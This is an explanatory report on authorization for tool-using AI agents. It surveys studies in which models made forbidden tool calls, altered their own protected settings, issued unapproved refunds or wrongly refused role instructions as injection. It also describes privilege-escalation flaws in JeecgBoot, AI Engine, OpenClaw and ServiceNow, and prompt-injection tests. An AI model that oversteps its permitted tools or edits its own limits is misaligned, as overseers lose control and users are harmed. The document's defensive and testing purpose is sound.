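Llama and Qwen are small models, and Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's cheaper ones. Stronger models seem to do better on average. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports that, across 27 models, the cheaper ones attempted unauthorized calls about three times as often as the flagships.

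*Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. In July 2026, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did office tasks under rules that forbade one tool. The models read in tool results that using the forbidden tool would count towards their target, which gave them some reason to cheat, but they never used it in 840 runs.

A model with no recorded violations may still break the rule occasionally. The runs of Terra, one of the two versions, fall into groups of 84, and for each group the upper 95% limit on the true violation rate is 3.5%. If a model broke the rule 3.5% of the time, a group of 84 independent runs would still have no violations about once in twenty tries (0.965⁸⁴ ≈ 0.05). The tasks were also routine, which makes them a milder test than a guest who keeps rewording her request.

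Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested 15 models against forged records in an agent's memory that claimed the authority to delete files. Although the system prompt explicitly prohibited deletion, the models called the delete tool in 1.76% of 7,500 trials. With attack texts from a different generator and a larger set of models, the rate was 3.68%. Leong has withdrawn several claims from an earlier version of the paper. Leong also shows that one set of trials under a more permissive prompt gives a rate of 1.2%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which delete calls count as failures, so none of these percentages should be treated as a property of the models alone.

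The wording of the rule matters too. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) studied an agent with a tool for changing its own settings, including limits on where it may write files and who may contact it. With no rule, a GPT-5.6 model changed a protected setting in 25 of 72 requests. A prompt that listed the six protected settings by name prevented changes in every request that used those names. It did not help when requests only described a goal. The model changed a protected setting in 10 of 36 such requests with the rule and 8 of 36 without it.

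By contrast, a prompt that described the forbidden effects stopped all the requests that described a goal but didn't help with requests that named a setting (19 of 36 got through, against 17 without the rule). Using both texts together still let 4 of 36 through. Similarly, a hotel's rule about "refunds" might work when a guest asks for a refund but fail when she asks to have the parking charge put back on her card.

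Hossain and Mahmud used only six wordings of each kind and repeated them, so their sample is smaller than it looks. Every request also gave the agent permission to change its settings, which conflicted with the rule. Still, the pattern fits Qwen's high rate on indirect requests in Uppala's experiment, though Llama and Haiku did not show this weakness.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) compared prompt rules with an outside check on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. The agents worked on imitations of two business systems. Without rules, they completed a forbidden change in 8.1% of trials. Six rules in the prompt reduced this to 5.5%, and adding the outside check reduced it to zero.

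The prompt had a much larger effect on the agents' answers, reducing the share that disclosed an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. A developer who judged the rules by reading the chat would think they worked far better than they did. The outside check reduced the share of completed tasks from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because some tasks asked for things it was supposed to block. Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, which uses a fuller version of the system in production.

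### A rate and a guarantee

A failure rate measures how one model behaved with one prompt on one set of requests, but an attacker looks for requests that work. The rate may also stop applying when the model's provider releases a new version or the developer rewords the prompt. Better models have lower failure rates, but these limits still apply.

The dispatcher's guarantee holds for any model and any guest, but only if the code, the user's role and the table of tools are correct. If a developer puts `refund` on the guests' list by mistake, the dispatcher will allow it every time. A model with a rule in its prompt might still refuse, which is a reason to keep the rule as well.

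The hotel can test the dispatcher without attack prompts. A programmer writes a refund call by hand, submits it in place of the model's output in a guest session, and confirms that the dispatcher refuses it. She then confirms that the same call works in a manager's session, because a broken refund tool would also send no money to guests.

Hossain and Mahmud took a similar precaution. Before running any model, their program confirmed that each protected setting could be changed when the check was absent. They also counted attempts. With the check in place, the agents tried to change a protected setting in 65 of 167 cases and never succeeded. In a separate test of another safeguard, the models never attempted a harmful action, so the lack of completed ones was no evidence that the safeguard worked.

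The guarantee comes from refusing the call, not from shortening the tool list. *AgentWeave* (2026), which proposes shorter lists for efficiency, and Millstone and colleagues both warn against relying on the list alone. A shorter list is still useful because it makes the model less likely to try a tool it shouldn't use. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), DeepSeek-v3.2 chose a more powerful tool than it needed in 46.4% of infrastructure tasks. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) combines the two measures, filtering the list first and then denying unexpected calls.

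Many rules cannot be enforced by removing a tool. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Only about 4–16% of the security rules Yan's method found had a matching built-in control. For example, Claude Code can block a particular command, but its built-in controls cannot recognise a password inside the code that a developer is about to save. The hotel's refund rule is easy to enforce because it concerns a whole tool, but a rule to be discreet about other guests would be much harder.

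### An agent that picks its own role

A server can also set the limits and let the agent choose among roles within them. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using a simulation of the access control in a product made by their employer, Skilder.

At the start of a session, the server fixes which roles the session may use. The agent begins with four general tools and none for the actual work. It requests the catalogue of available roles and loads one, which gives it that role's instructions and tools. It then asks Skilder's server to run a tool. Code that does the job of the hotel's dispatcher, which Stettler and colleagues call a router, refuses any tool outside the loaded roles.

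The study compared Skilder with a single agent that had all 15 tools, and with a coordinating model that passed work to specialist agents. It covered 13 scenarios and six models, mostly with ten trials each. In the scenario closest to the hotel's problem, a user in a support chat claims that a manager has approved deleting some accounts and presses the agent to delete them. Each row of the table covers 60 trials.

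| Set-up | Safe response | Deletion carried out | Administrator tools out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all tools | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Coordinator with all specialists | 57 | 3 | 0 |
| Coordinator with specialists limited by role | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Skilder | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The single agent had a generic prompt and hints in the tool descriptions, so its trials did not test a firm prohibition. The results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.7, Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B each responded safely in all ten trials, GPT-5.5 in four, Gemma 4 31B in one and Ministral 3 14B in none.

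Giving the coordinator all the specialists is like letting a model choose the agent. In half the trials, the coordinator passed the request to the administrator specialist, whose own judgement was then the only protection. When the available specialists were limited by role, the design was close to the hotel's and did exactly as well as Skilder. The safety therefore came from setting the limit outside the model, which either design can do. Stettler and colleagues accept this, and argue that Skilder's advantage is having the controls in one place.

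In another scenario, a customer requested a $1,200 refund when the support role's limit was $500. The single agent issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. Skilder allowed none above $500, but a model tried to exceed the limit only once, so the check was barely tested. In nine trials, Qwen or Ministral issued a $500 refund instead, without the customer's agreement. The router allowed these because they were within the limit. The specialist agents had no limit on the refund amount, even when the server restricted them by role, a gap that condition 4 addresses.

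Some models had difficulty loading a role. On four kinds of ordinary task, Skilder's agents passed 198 of 240 trials, compared with 229 for the single agent. Qwen handled a simple refund request correctly in one trial of ten, compared with five when it could see all the tools. Ministral failed all ten trials with a vague billing complaint but passed nine as a single agent. Haiku, Gemma and GPT-5.5 passed every ordinary task.

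In three of ten refund trials, Opus 4.7 mistook the role's instructions for prompt injection and told the customer that it was ignoring them. The mistake is understandable because the instructions arrived as the result of a tool call, as indirect injection does. A server that picks the agent can put the role's instructions in the system prompt from the start.

### Whether the server or the agent should choose

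For an anonymous guest, the choice hardly matters, because the catalogue would contain only the guest role and loading it would be an extra step. Skilder's approach is more useful for employees with several roles, since one agent can move between them and the log records each change. It also uses fewer tokens when there are many tools. With 225 tools, a simple lookup took 9,084 tokens, compared with 51,330 for the agent that received the whole list. With 30 tools, the two approaches used about the same number of tokens, and the hotel has only seven tools.

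Letting the agent choose its own role adds little protection against an attacker. Anyone who can steer the agent can get it to load any role the session allows, and roles it loaded earlier stay available. Suppose a manager's agent has loaded only a role for reading reviews. A review containing malicious instructions could lead it to load the refund role. Requiring the manager to switch roles with a button would prevent this.

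Skilder also fixes the available roles at the start of the session. A manager who loses her job during a session could keep her access until it ends, unless the server checks again. The company gateway in *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) doesn't let the agent choose a role. It determines the permitted tools from the caller's identity when the agent asks for the list, and again for every call.

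## JeecgBoot and AI Engine: administrator tools offered to the wrong users

A dispatcher can refuse only the calls that reach it, so condition 2 requires every route to the tools to enforce the user's role. Two products violated this condition in the spring of 2026. JeecgBoot, an open-source platform for building business software, gave administrator tools to anonymous visitors in a public chat. AI Engine, a WordPress plugin, let anyone with an account call such tools through an entry point separate from its chat. In both cases, people with few or no rights could make themselves administrators without deceiving a language model.

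### Four tools in a public chat

Companies can put JeecgBoot's AI chat on a public website, so the server accepts messages from people who have not logged in. This part is deliberate, according to *JeecgBoot 3.9.0, 3.9.1 Improper Access Controls*, a report that a researcher called anch0r submitted in March 2026 to VulDB, a database of software vulnerabilities. The flaw it describes is now publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-5616.

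A company can have several chat applications, and the browser's request names the one to use. If it names none, the server uses a default application. The code loaded four tools for that default application without checking who was connected. One created a user with any password, one looked up a user's phone number and email address, one listed the system's roles, and one gave any role to any user. The first and last do much the same as the hotel's `create_user` and `grant_role`.

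A visitor could ask the assistant which roles existed, have it create an account with a password she chose, and then have it make that account an administrator. She could then log in through the normal login page. The attack worked on any installation where the company had connected a language model.

The attack needed no prompt injection, because the visitor asked for what the tools were built to do, in words a real administrator might use. The model had no information that distinguished her from an administrator. Training the model to resist manipulation would not have helped much, and a filter that looks for attack text would have found nothing to flag in her three polite requests.

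JeecgBoot had a partial separation, since it loaded the administrator tools only for conversations in the default application. But the visitor chose the application, and could select the default by leaving a field empty. JeecgBoot therefore fell back to the application with the administrator tools, whereas the hotel's router sends anyone with an unknown role to the guest agent.

The published scores understate the flaw's severity. VulDB's catalogue entry, *JeecgBoot AI Chat JeecgBizToolsProvider.java missing authentication* (2026), rates it 7.3 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 6.9 on a newer one. Both scores rate the damage to the system's data and operation as low, which is hard to reconcile with a stranger becoming administrator. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted in the entry on 7 April 2026 that it knew of no exploitation but that attackers could automate the attack.

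### Why a login check was not enough

anch0r proposed a small fix. Before loading the four tools, the code would look for a username in the request, and it would load them only if it found one. Anonymous visitors could go on chatting without the tools.

This stops strangers, but everyone with an account still gets all four tools. That would include every hotel guest who had registered to see her booking, or a warehouse clerk at a company that runs its internal software on JeecgBoot. The clerk could ask the assistant to make him an administrator.

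The tools themselves would probably not have blocked the clerk. In the reported attack, they created an account and promoted it for a caller with no identity, so they cannot have been checking the caller's rights effectively. The proposed fix changes when the tools load but not how they work.

The project then merged a fix for its next release, according to VulDB. Neither the VulDB entry nor the US government's copy of it, NVD's *CVE-2026-5616 Detail* (2026), explains what the fix checks. Both class the flaw as missing authentication, so the fix may only check that a user is logged in, without checking for administrator rights. A company can find out by logging in to a test copy as an employee without those rights and asking the assistant to create an account.

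A better fix would make each tool require the same permission as the corresponding page of the ordinary software. If only certain employees can open the page for adding users, the tool that adds users should check for that permission when it runs. The check would block the clerk whichever application had loaded the tool, so someone who later added it to another chat could not accidentally give the clerk access again.

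Other parts of JeecgBoot's AI module also required only a login. VulDB's *JeecgBoot 3.9.1 Improper Access Controls* describes how any logged-in user of version 3.9.1 could read the company's stored keys for services such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Anyone who took the keys could have used them at the company's expense. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9604* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists version 3.9.2 as the fix. But 3.9.2 still let any logged-in user make the server send requests to addresses the user chose, including machines on the company's internal network, according to VulDB's *jeecgboot JeecgBoot <= v3.9.2 SSRF*.

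### The other entrance to a WordPress site

More than 100,000 websites use AI Engine, a WordPress plugin that gives a site a chatbot for visitors. It can also run an MCP server that lets outside programs such as Claude or ChatGPT manage the site. According to the plugin's WordPress.org page, these programs can install plugins, run database queries and manage a shop's orders and customers. The MCP server can also create users and change their roles.

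Even a perfectly configured chatbot, with a few harmless tools for visitors and every check in the right place, would not have protected the MCP server. An attacker could connect to the server directly and send tool calls she had written herself, without using a language model. The server's security therefore depended on its own checks on who could connect, and the plugin got these wrong three times in a year.

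The MCP server originally admitted any logged-in user, so even a subscriber, the lowest WordPress role, could connect and promote herself to administrator. On sites with open registration, anyone can become a subscriber. Wordfence, which sells security software for WordPress, discovered the flaw in May 2025 and described it in *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025).

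Site owners could set a secret token that programs were supposed to present, but the code checked the token only if a request contained one. Without a token, a request from any logged-in user was still accepted. The developer, Jordy Meow, released a fix on 18 June 2025 that admitted only administrators by default and refused requests without a token on sites that had set one.

The October 2025 flaw in AI Engine exposed the token itself. An option called "No-Auth URL" put the token into the web address of the MCP server, so a program needed only the address to connect. WordPress publishes an index of the addresses at which other programs can reach a site, and the plugin had not excluded this one. Anyone could therefore read the token in the index and act as the site's administrator, according to Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine*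 (2025), which rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10.

The researcher Emiliano Versini reported the flaw one day after it entered the code, and Meow released a fix on 19 October. The update removes the address from the index, but someone could already have copied the token, so owners who had used the option also had to replace it.

Both flaws affected only sites whose owners had turned on features that were off by default. Those defaults must have protected many sites, but people who used the MCP server were at risk.

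### A valid token for the wrong person

Version 3.4.9, released on 12 May 2026, let programs connect through OAuth, a standard in which a person logs in and approves a program's access, and the program receives a token. This was safer in one respect than the secret token, which let anyone who held it act as the site's administrator. Each OAuth token belonged to a particular user, so the server could tell users apart.

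AI Engine's MCP server identified its users but gave them all the same access. Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026) reports that any valid OAuth token opened the server, even a subscriber's, and that a subscriber could use it to become an administrator. The vulnerability is CVE-2026-8719, with a severity score of 8.8.

*CVE-2026-8719*, an anonymous blogger's analysis of the code, describes two missing checks. Anyone with an account could open the page for approving programs, so a subscriber could approve her own program. When the MCP server later received her token, it looked up the token's owner, set her as the current user and let the request through without checking her role.

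One more check could have stopped the subscriber. AI Engine gives each MCP tool a level and compares it with a role before running the tool. But that role is a single setting for the whole MCP server and defaults to "admin", so the check treated subscribers the same as administrators. This flaw is easy to miss when skimming the code, because the role check has a sensible name and is in the right place.

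The faulty lines seem to have been in the plugin for almost a year. The corrected code that Wordfence printed in June 2025 already has a branch that accepts any valid OAuth token without checking the owner's role. Wordfence lists only version 3.4.9 as affected, so the branch presumably had no tokens to accept until that version added the code that issues them. The compiler in Hardy's memoir failed in a similar way when the company gave it a new permission without changing its code.

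Meow fixed the flaw in version 3.5.0, four days after 3.4.9, according to *MCP tools need action level authorization*. Only administrators can now approve a program, and the server checks the token owner's role again each time a program uses the token. Some subscribers may have obtained tokens during those four days, and the repeated check disabled these once the site updated. It also disables the tokens of an administrator who later loses the role.

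Each way of connecting to AI Engine had its own code for letting people in, and each new one could leave out the role. A builder can avoid this by letting the various logins establish only who the user is, and putting the decision about tools in a single place after them. In the hotel's code, it might look like this:

```
tool_request(request):
  session = identify(request)        # cookie, secret token or OAuth
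  agent   = AGENTS.get(current_role(session), AGENTS["guest"])
  if request.tool not in agent.tools:
    return "refused"
  return run(request.tool, request.arguments,
             session.user, agent.credentials)
```

A developer who adds a login method changes only `identify`. She can still make a mistake there, such as accepting a false identity, but she cannot forget the role check.

### Administrators only, or a rule for each tool

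Admitting only administrators makes AI Engine's MCP server safer but less useful. An editor who wants an agent to correct spelling in blog posts cannot connect one unless somebody makes her an administrator, which gives her and the agent far more permissions than the job requires.

A user of Drupal, another system for building websites, ran into the same limitation in its MCP module. In *Add the ability to limit permission for each mcp tool*, dipakmdhrm points out that anyone who gets past the module's login can use all of its tools. dipakmdhrm asks for a way to let only content editors use tools that change the site's data fields, while anonymous visitors could use a search tool, much like the hotel's division between managers and guests. Another user closed the request as a duplicate.

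Another WordPress plugin comes closer to this design. According to its description, *Secure MCP Server*, each request runs as the user who approved the program, and every tool's own permission check still applies. An editor's agent could then edit posts but could not do anything an editor may not do. This is the vendor's account, and the design, like Avo's, depends on every tool having a correct check.

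A single rule for all administrators can also be too coarse. WordPress can run a network of sites from one installation, with an administrator for each site and a network administrator above them. In versions 2.8.0 to 3.6.0 of AI Engine, the administrator of a single site could use the MCP tools to take over any account on the network, including the network administrator's, according to WPScan's *AI Engine 2.8.0* (2026). The tools did not check whether the caller had rights over the account she was changing. None of the earlier fixes removed this flaw, because they dealt with who could reach the tools. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75796* (2026) records that Meow fixed it in version 3.6.1.

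INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15988* describes a later flaw in the OAuth code that let an attacker without an account create an administrator account if she could get a real administrator to click a link. Wordfence's list of recent flaws in the plugin includes ten more, six of them classed as missing authorization, though most of these are minor. According to AI Engine's *Changelog* (2026), version 3.6.3 added another route to the same MCP tools, a chat in the site's administration area that can use them to work on the site. The chat asks the user for approval before running any tool that changes the site.

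### How many public chatbots have tools

Nobody seems to have counted how many websites make the same mistake as JeecgBoot and AI Engine. The closest thing to a count is *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), which found the 17 chatbot plugins it studied on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025. These included the sites of universities, local governments and international airports.

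Few of the chatbots had tools at the time. In April 2025, Kaya and colleagues identified 144 with active tools, all using the most popular plugin in the survey, which had introduced tools only in February. About 7,600 sites used that plugin, so roughly 2% of them had turned tools on within two months. The true total must have been higher, because other plugins also supported tools, but Kaya and colleagues could count active tools only for this plugin, whose web pages revealed them.

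Most of the tools were fairly harmless. Among the chatbots, 43 could search the web, 40 could offer appointments through the booking service Calendly and 10 could send notifications on the messaging service Slack. Another 42 had tools written by the site's own developer, for example to track orders or hand a customer over to an employee. An administrator tool would most likely be among these. Kaya and colleagues did not test the developer-written tools, because calling an unknown tool on somebody else's website might change something. The survey therefore does not show how many visitors could reach a tool meant for staff.

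They did test the Slack tool, on their own copy of the plugin's set-up, with a chatbot that sold water bottles. The chatbot was instructed to notify one channel whenever a customer mentioned certain topics. The attacker tried to make it post a suspicious link in a channel that the whole company reads. When the attacker just typed into the chat, the attack worked in 2 of 150 attempts on five OpenAI models, 32 of 90 on three Anthropic models and all 90 on three Google models. The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 20%, which doesn't match its table of results. Stricter general instructions in the system prompt made almost no difference.

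These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The site's developer can prevent this particular attack on any model by setting the channel in code, following OpenAI's advice not to have a model fill in values the program already has. The visitor could still get a link into the message, but it would only go to the channel the developer chose.

Eight of the plugins made such attacks easier by storing the conversation in the visitor's browser, which sent it back with every message. The plugins did not check whether the visitor had altered it, so she could forge messages from the chatbot and, in seven of the eight, from the developer. On 300 live sites, adding a forged developer message raised the success rate of asking for the system prompt from 1% to 56%. In the Slack test, forged developer messages raised the attacker's success rate on OpenAI's models from about 1%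 to 43%. The hotel's server avoids this by storing the conversation itself and accepting only the new message from the browser. The developer of the most popular plugin fixed the problem after Kaya and colleagues reported it.

That plugin also sent the arguments and raw results of tool calls to the visitor's browser before the model had processed them. If the hotel's chat did this, a guest could read everything `show_my_booking` returned, including any staff notes the model would have left out of its reply.

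### Calling every tool as every role

The hotel can test for such holes before somebody else finds them. A tester lists every way to reach the tools, then calls every tool through each of them as every kind of user, and checks that any call the user's role does not permit is refused.

The hotel's system has four entrances, which are its website chat, phone app, WhatsApp number and MCP server. Its users are visitors who have not logged in, guests with an account, and managers. Testing each of the seven tools with every kind of user at every entrance takes 84 calls (4 × 3 × 7). The four manager tools must reject the 32 calls that come from visitors and guests. A script can make all 84 calls in a few minutes on a test copy of the system with invented bookings.

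Developers should list the entrances by searching the code for every place that runs `refund` and tracing each one back to whoever can trigger it. A list based on the hotel's menus and web pages would miss an entrance that has no page, such as an old address that the phone app no longer uses. Two ways of logging in to the same server should count as two entrances because they can pass through different code, as AI Engine's secret token and OAuth tokens did.

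As in the earlier test of the hotel's dispatcher, the script should submit the tool calls without a model. The tester should then check the database, because a program can create the account and still return an error.

Some calls should omit details such as the application name or the token. JeecgBoot loaded its administrator tools when the browser named no application, and AI Engine's first MCP server let in subscribers who sent no token. The script can repeat each forbidden call with an empty role, no token, an expired token, and the token of a manager who has since lost her job. The server should refuse all of these calls.

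Applied to the flaws in this section, the test would have found some and missed others.

| Flaw | Would the test have found it? |
|---|---|
| JeecgBoot: administrator tools in the public chat | Yes, if one call names no application |
| AI Engine, June 2025: MCP server open to subscribers | Yes, if a subscriber calls without a token |
| AI Engine, October 2025: token in a public index | No, because the server refuses callers who lack the token |
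| AI Engine, May 2026: any OAuth token accepted | Yes, if OAuth counts as an entrance of its own |
| AI Engine, August 2026: takeover of accounts on other sites | Only if an administrator of one site tries to change an account on another |
| AI Engine, 2026: an administrator clicks a malicious link | No, because the request comes from a real administrator's browser |

To find a leaked token, the tester has to read everything the server sends to a visitor who has not logged in, including indexes and the source of its web pages. To defend against the malicious link, the server needs to accept changes only from a form it has just shown to the administrator.

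The hotel should run the script before every release and add new tools and entry points to it as they appear. Subscribers could not get in through AI Engine's OAuth entry point until version 3.4.9, so a test of the previous version would have found nothing wrong there.

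## OpenClaw and ServiceNow: deciding who is writing

A script that logs in as each role and calls every tool won't detect that a stranger can also obtain a manager's session, because the server correctly gives that session the manager's tools. Condition 3 therefore requires the role to come from a proven identity. Two products got this wrong. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people reach through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, trusted connections because of where they seemed to come from. ServiceNow, whose software large organisations use for IT support and other internal services, accepted an email address as proof of who was writing.

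### How OpenClaw picks an agent

OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer or on a rented server. Its central program, the gateway, receives messages from all the connected apps and passes each one to an agent. An owner can set up several agents. Each has its own folder of files, its own credentials and its own conversation store, according to a copy of the project's documentation published by OpenClawBot.

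The owner writes rules called bindings that connect messages to agents. According to OpenClaw's *Channel routing*, the gateway tries the most specific rules first. A binding can name one person or group chat, members with certain roles on a Discord server, a whole Discord server, a Slack team, one of the owner's accounts on an app, or the entire app. If no binding matches, the message goes to a default agent. The model has no part in the routing. The rule for Discord roles is the most similar to the hotel's router, although a role is only as trustworthy as the people who assign it.

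OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* works through an example with an owner and his family.

| | Owner's agent | Family agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages it receives | All that match no binding | Those in one WhatsApp group |
| Tools | All | Reading files |
| Where it runs | Directly on the owner's computer | In a container, walled off from the rest of the computer |

OpenClaw limits tools in several layers, including one for all agents, one for each agent and one for sandboxes (restricted environments such as the container). A later layer can remove tools but can't restore one that an earlier layer denied. If the owner denies the browser to all agents, he can't give it back to the family agent by mistake. If an allowlist leaves an agent with no tools, OpenClaw stops with an error before it contacts the model.

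The weak point is in the first row of the table. Suppose the owner's cousin belongs to the family group, where she gets an agent that can only read files. If the owner has approved her as a contact and she writes to the assistant directly, no binding matches, so the gateway gives her the owner's agent, which can run commands on his computer. The hotel's router instead sends anyone it doesn't recognise to the guest agent. The owner can get the same behaviour from OpenClaw by making the family agent the default and binding only his own account to the powerful one.

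OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes the default approval process, called pairing. An unknown sender receives a code, and the assistant ignores her until the owner approves the code. Codes expire after an hour, and each app can have at most three pending requests. If the cousin reads her code to the owner over the phone, it helps him confirm that the request is hers. If he approves a pending request only because he expects her to write that afternoon, he may be admitting someone else.

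On WhatsApp, the approval also applies to the whole account rather than to one agent, according to a copy of the documentation from ClawCentral, a derived project. Once the owner has approved his cousin, only the bindings keep her from reaching his own agent.

### Several people writing to one agent

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. The project supports a gateway for one person or for a team whose members trust each other. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or at least under separate operating system accounts.

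On 9 January 2026, OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, stated in its documentation that multiple agents let several people share one gateway while keeping their data isolated. By May, it had narrowed its stated security model to one trusted operator per gateway. The September version also allows trusted teams, but OpenClaw still tells anyone with hostile users to use separate gateways and credentials.

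OpenClaw's defaults help explain the warning. Direct messages to an agent share one conversation unless the owner chooses a setting that separates them by sender, so an agent could repeat to the cousin what the owner's brother told it. Giving each person their own agent doesn't fully separate them either, because an agent that runs outside a sandbox can by default list, read and search every other agent's conversations and send those agents messages. The owner's agent can therefore read the family's conversations, although the sandboxed family agent can't read the owner's. Owners can narrow this access or turn off messaging between agents.

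These defaults may suit a household. If a hotel put OpenClaw on its WhatsApp number and bound guests to one agent and managers to another, it would be using OpenClaw in a way the project explicitly does not support. If a researcher reported that the managers' agent could read guests' conversations, the project would close the report without action, because it does not count default access between agents as a vulnerability.

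A builder could also confuse OpenClaw's session key with the hotel's session, which records a login. The key is only a label, made from such things as the agent's name, the app and the number of a group chat, that the gateway uses to choose which conversation to load. According to the trust model, the key does not prove authorization. If a server accepted it as a login, anyone who could work out the label could get in.

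### The open control panels of January 2026

OpenClaw's gateway also serves a web control panel for managing the assistant. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the panel uses the same network port as the gateway's other connections. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but in a container it listens on all addresses.

In January 2026, when the program was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, some of these panels were open to strangers on the internet. The gateway trusted connections from its own machine, presumably because anyone who could make one was already using the owner's computer. But some owners had put a reverse proxy, a program that accepts connections from the internet and forwards them to another program, on the same machine as the gateway. Every forwarded connection then reached the gateway from that machine, wherever it started,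 so the gateway treated strangers as local users and let them in.

Someone who reaches the panel this way doesn't have to send the assistant a message, so the bindings and the restricted family agent offer no protection. They could do a lot of damage, because OpenClaw's trust model treats anyone who can change the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator, and by default the owner's agent can run commands on the computer without asking for approval.

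The gateway's test correctly found that the connection came from the same machine, but that didn't establish who was writing. A server can detect only the last stretch of a connection's path, and everyone's connection was now reaching the gateway through the proxy.

OpenClaw now has a mode for running behind a proxy, which its *Trusted proxy* describes. The owner lists the proxies' addresses, and the gateway rejects requests from any other address. It then reads the user's name from a header that the proxy adds. In this mode the panel no longer requires a paired device, so the proxy's own login and the list of permitted users decide who gets in. If the owner forgets to require a login at the proxy, the security hole remains, but it is in the proxy instead of OpenClaw.

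A proxy on the same machine needs an extra setting. OpenClaw warns that this setting gives every program on the machine the same trust as the proxy. OpenClaw also calls for the usual precautions with identity headers, such as deleting any that arrive from outside.

A connection's origin can still be useful as long as little depends on it alone. OpenClaw lets owners automatically approve new devices that connect from listed addresses. This feature is off by default, applies only to devices that request no permissions over the gateway, and never grants access to the control panel. Another feature, on by default, has the gateway use the new device's address to log in to it over an encrypted connection and look for the cryptographic key that made the request. The gateway approves the device only if the keys match.

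### What a phone number or a username proves

The hotel could make the same mistake with any clue that someone is a manager. Each clue below is right most of the time, so a developer might come to rely on it.

| What the hotel's server sees | Who else could produce it |
|---|---|
| A connection from the server's own machine | Anyone whose traffic passes through a proxy there |
| An address on the office network | A guest, if the Wi-Fi is poorly separated, or someone controlling an infected office computer |
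| A manager's WhatsApp number | Anyone holding her unlocked phone, or someone who has taken over her number |
| A manager's username on a messaging app | Whoever claims the name after she gives it up |
| A manager's email address in a request | Anyone who knows the address |

According to advisories collected by GitLab, OpenClaw's list of permitted Telegram users could match a person's username instead of the fixed number that Telegram assigns to each account. Users can change their usernames, and other people can then take the old ones. If a former manager's old username was still on the list, whoever took it would have been permitted.

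Another of these advisories concerns Slack. If the owner allowed everyone to send the assistant direct messages, the program also let everyone give it privileged commands. Part of this risk remains in the settings. OpenClaw warns that an empty list of permitted senders effectively leaves commands open to everyone on that app, though an owner might easily assume that it admits nobody. The owner can avoid this by writing a separate list of the people who may give commands.

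The hotel can rely on a WhatsApp number to continue a conversation about breakfast, but the number is a poor basis for opening the administrator agent. The person holding the phone may not have proved their identity to the hotel or to WhatsApp that day.

### BodySnatcher: an email address as a login

ServiceNow's customers can let employees use its chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. ServiceNow then has to check whether each message comes from the connected chat program and which employee wrote it. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that neither check worked in a set of connections that ServiceNow had added for AI agents. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

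The connected program identified itself with a secret, much like a password. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to all its customers, so anyone who learned it could send messages to every customer where these connections were active. The secret alone gave the sender no employee's rights, but she could also supply an email address, and ServiceNow then linked her to the account with that address without further proof. An outsider with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore write as that administrator. The customer's single sign-on and second factors did not stop her, because she never passed through the login page.

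Linking accounts by email address can be reasonable when the address comes from a program that has checked it. If Slack logs an employee in and passes on her address, ServiceNow is relying on Slack's login. That works only if nobody else can pose as Slack. Once the secret was the same everywhere, anyone who had it could pose as Slack and send an address that nobody had checked.

AppOmni considered the impersonation a fairly minor risk by itself. An attacker could write to a customer's support staff as a trusted colleague and ask for a favour, but she couldn't see their replies, which went to an address she didn't control. The AI agents made it much worse, because ServiceNow had included an example agent that could create records in any table of the customer's database, including those for users and their roles. The attacker could have this agent create an account and make it an administrator,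 using one general tool where the hotel has separate `create_user` and `grant_role` tools. She could then set the account's password through the ordinary forgotten-password page.

The tool did ask for confirmation before creating each record, but the request went to the person in the chat, who was the attacker. She couldn't read it but could send her approval anyway. AWS and others recommend that a person approve dangerous operations. This case shows that the approval also has to come through a login that the person in the chat might not have. At the hotel, a manager could approve large refunds on a separate page that requires her password.

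Costello also found an internal route that could start any active AI agent if the user had the necessary permissions. Many people had assumed that an agent could not be started until a company made it available on some channel. The route broke condition 2 as well, and it exposed companies that thought they had left the example agent unused.

The agent ran with the impersonated user's rights, which were sufficient. Every control on tools could therefore have worked as designed, since none of them checks how the sender became an administrator. A router would have read "administrator" from the account and picked the administrator agent, the dispatcher would have found the tool on that agent's list, and a per-call check would have confirmed that administrators may create users.

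### Dates, severity and the fix

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it by replacing the secrets and removing the example agent. On 30 October, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, according to its advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. Customers who run the software themselves had to install the update. The fixed versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of the application for AI agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the interface for outside chat programs.

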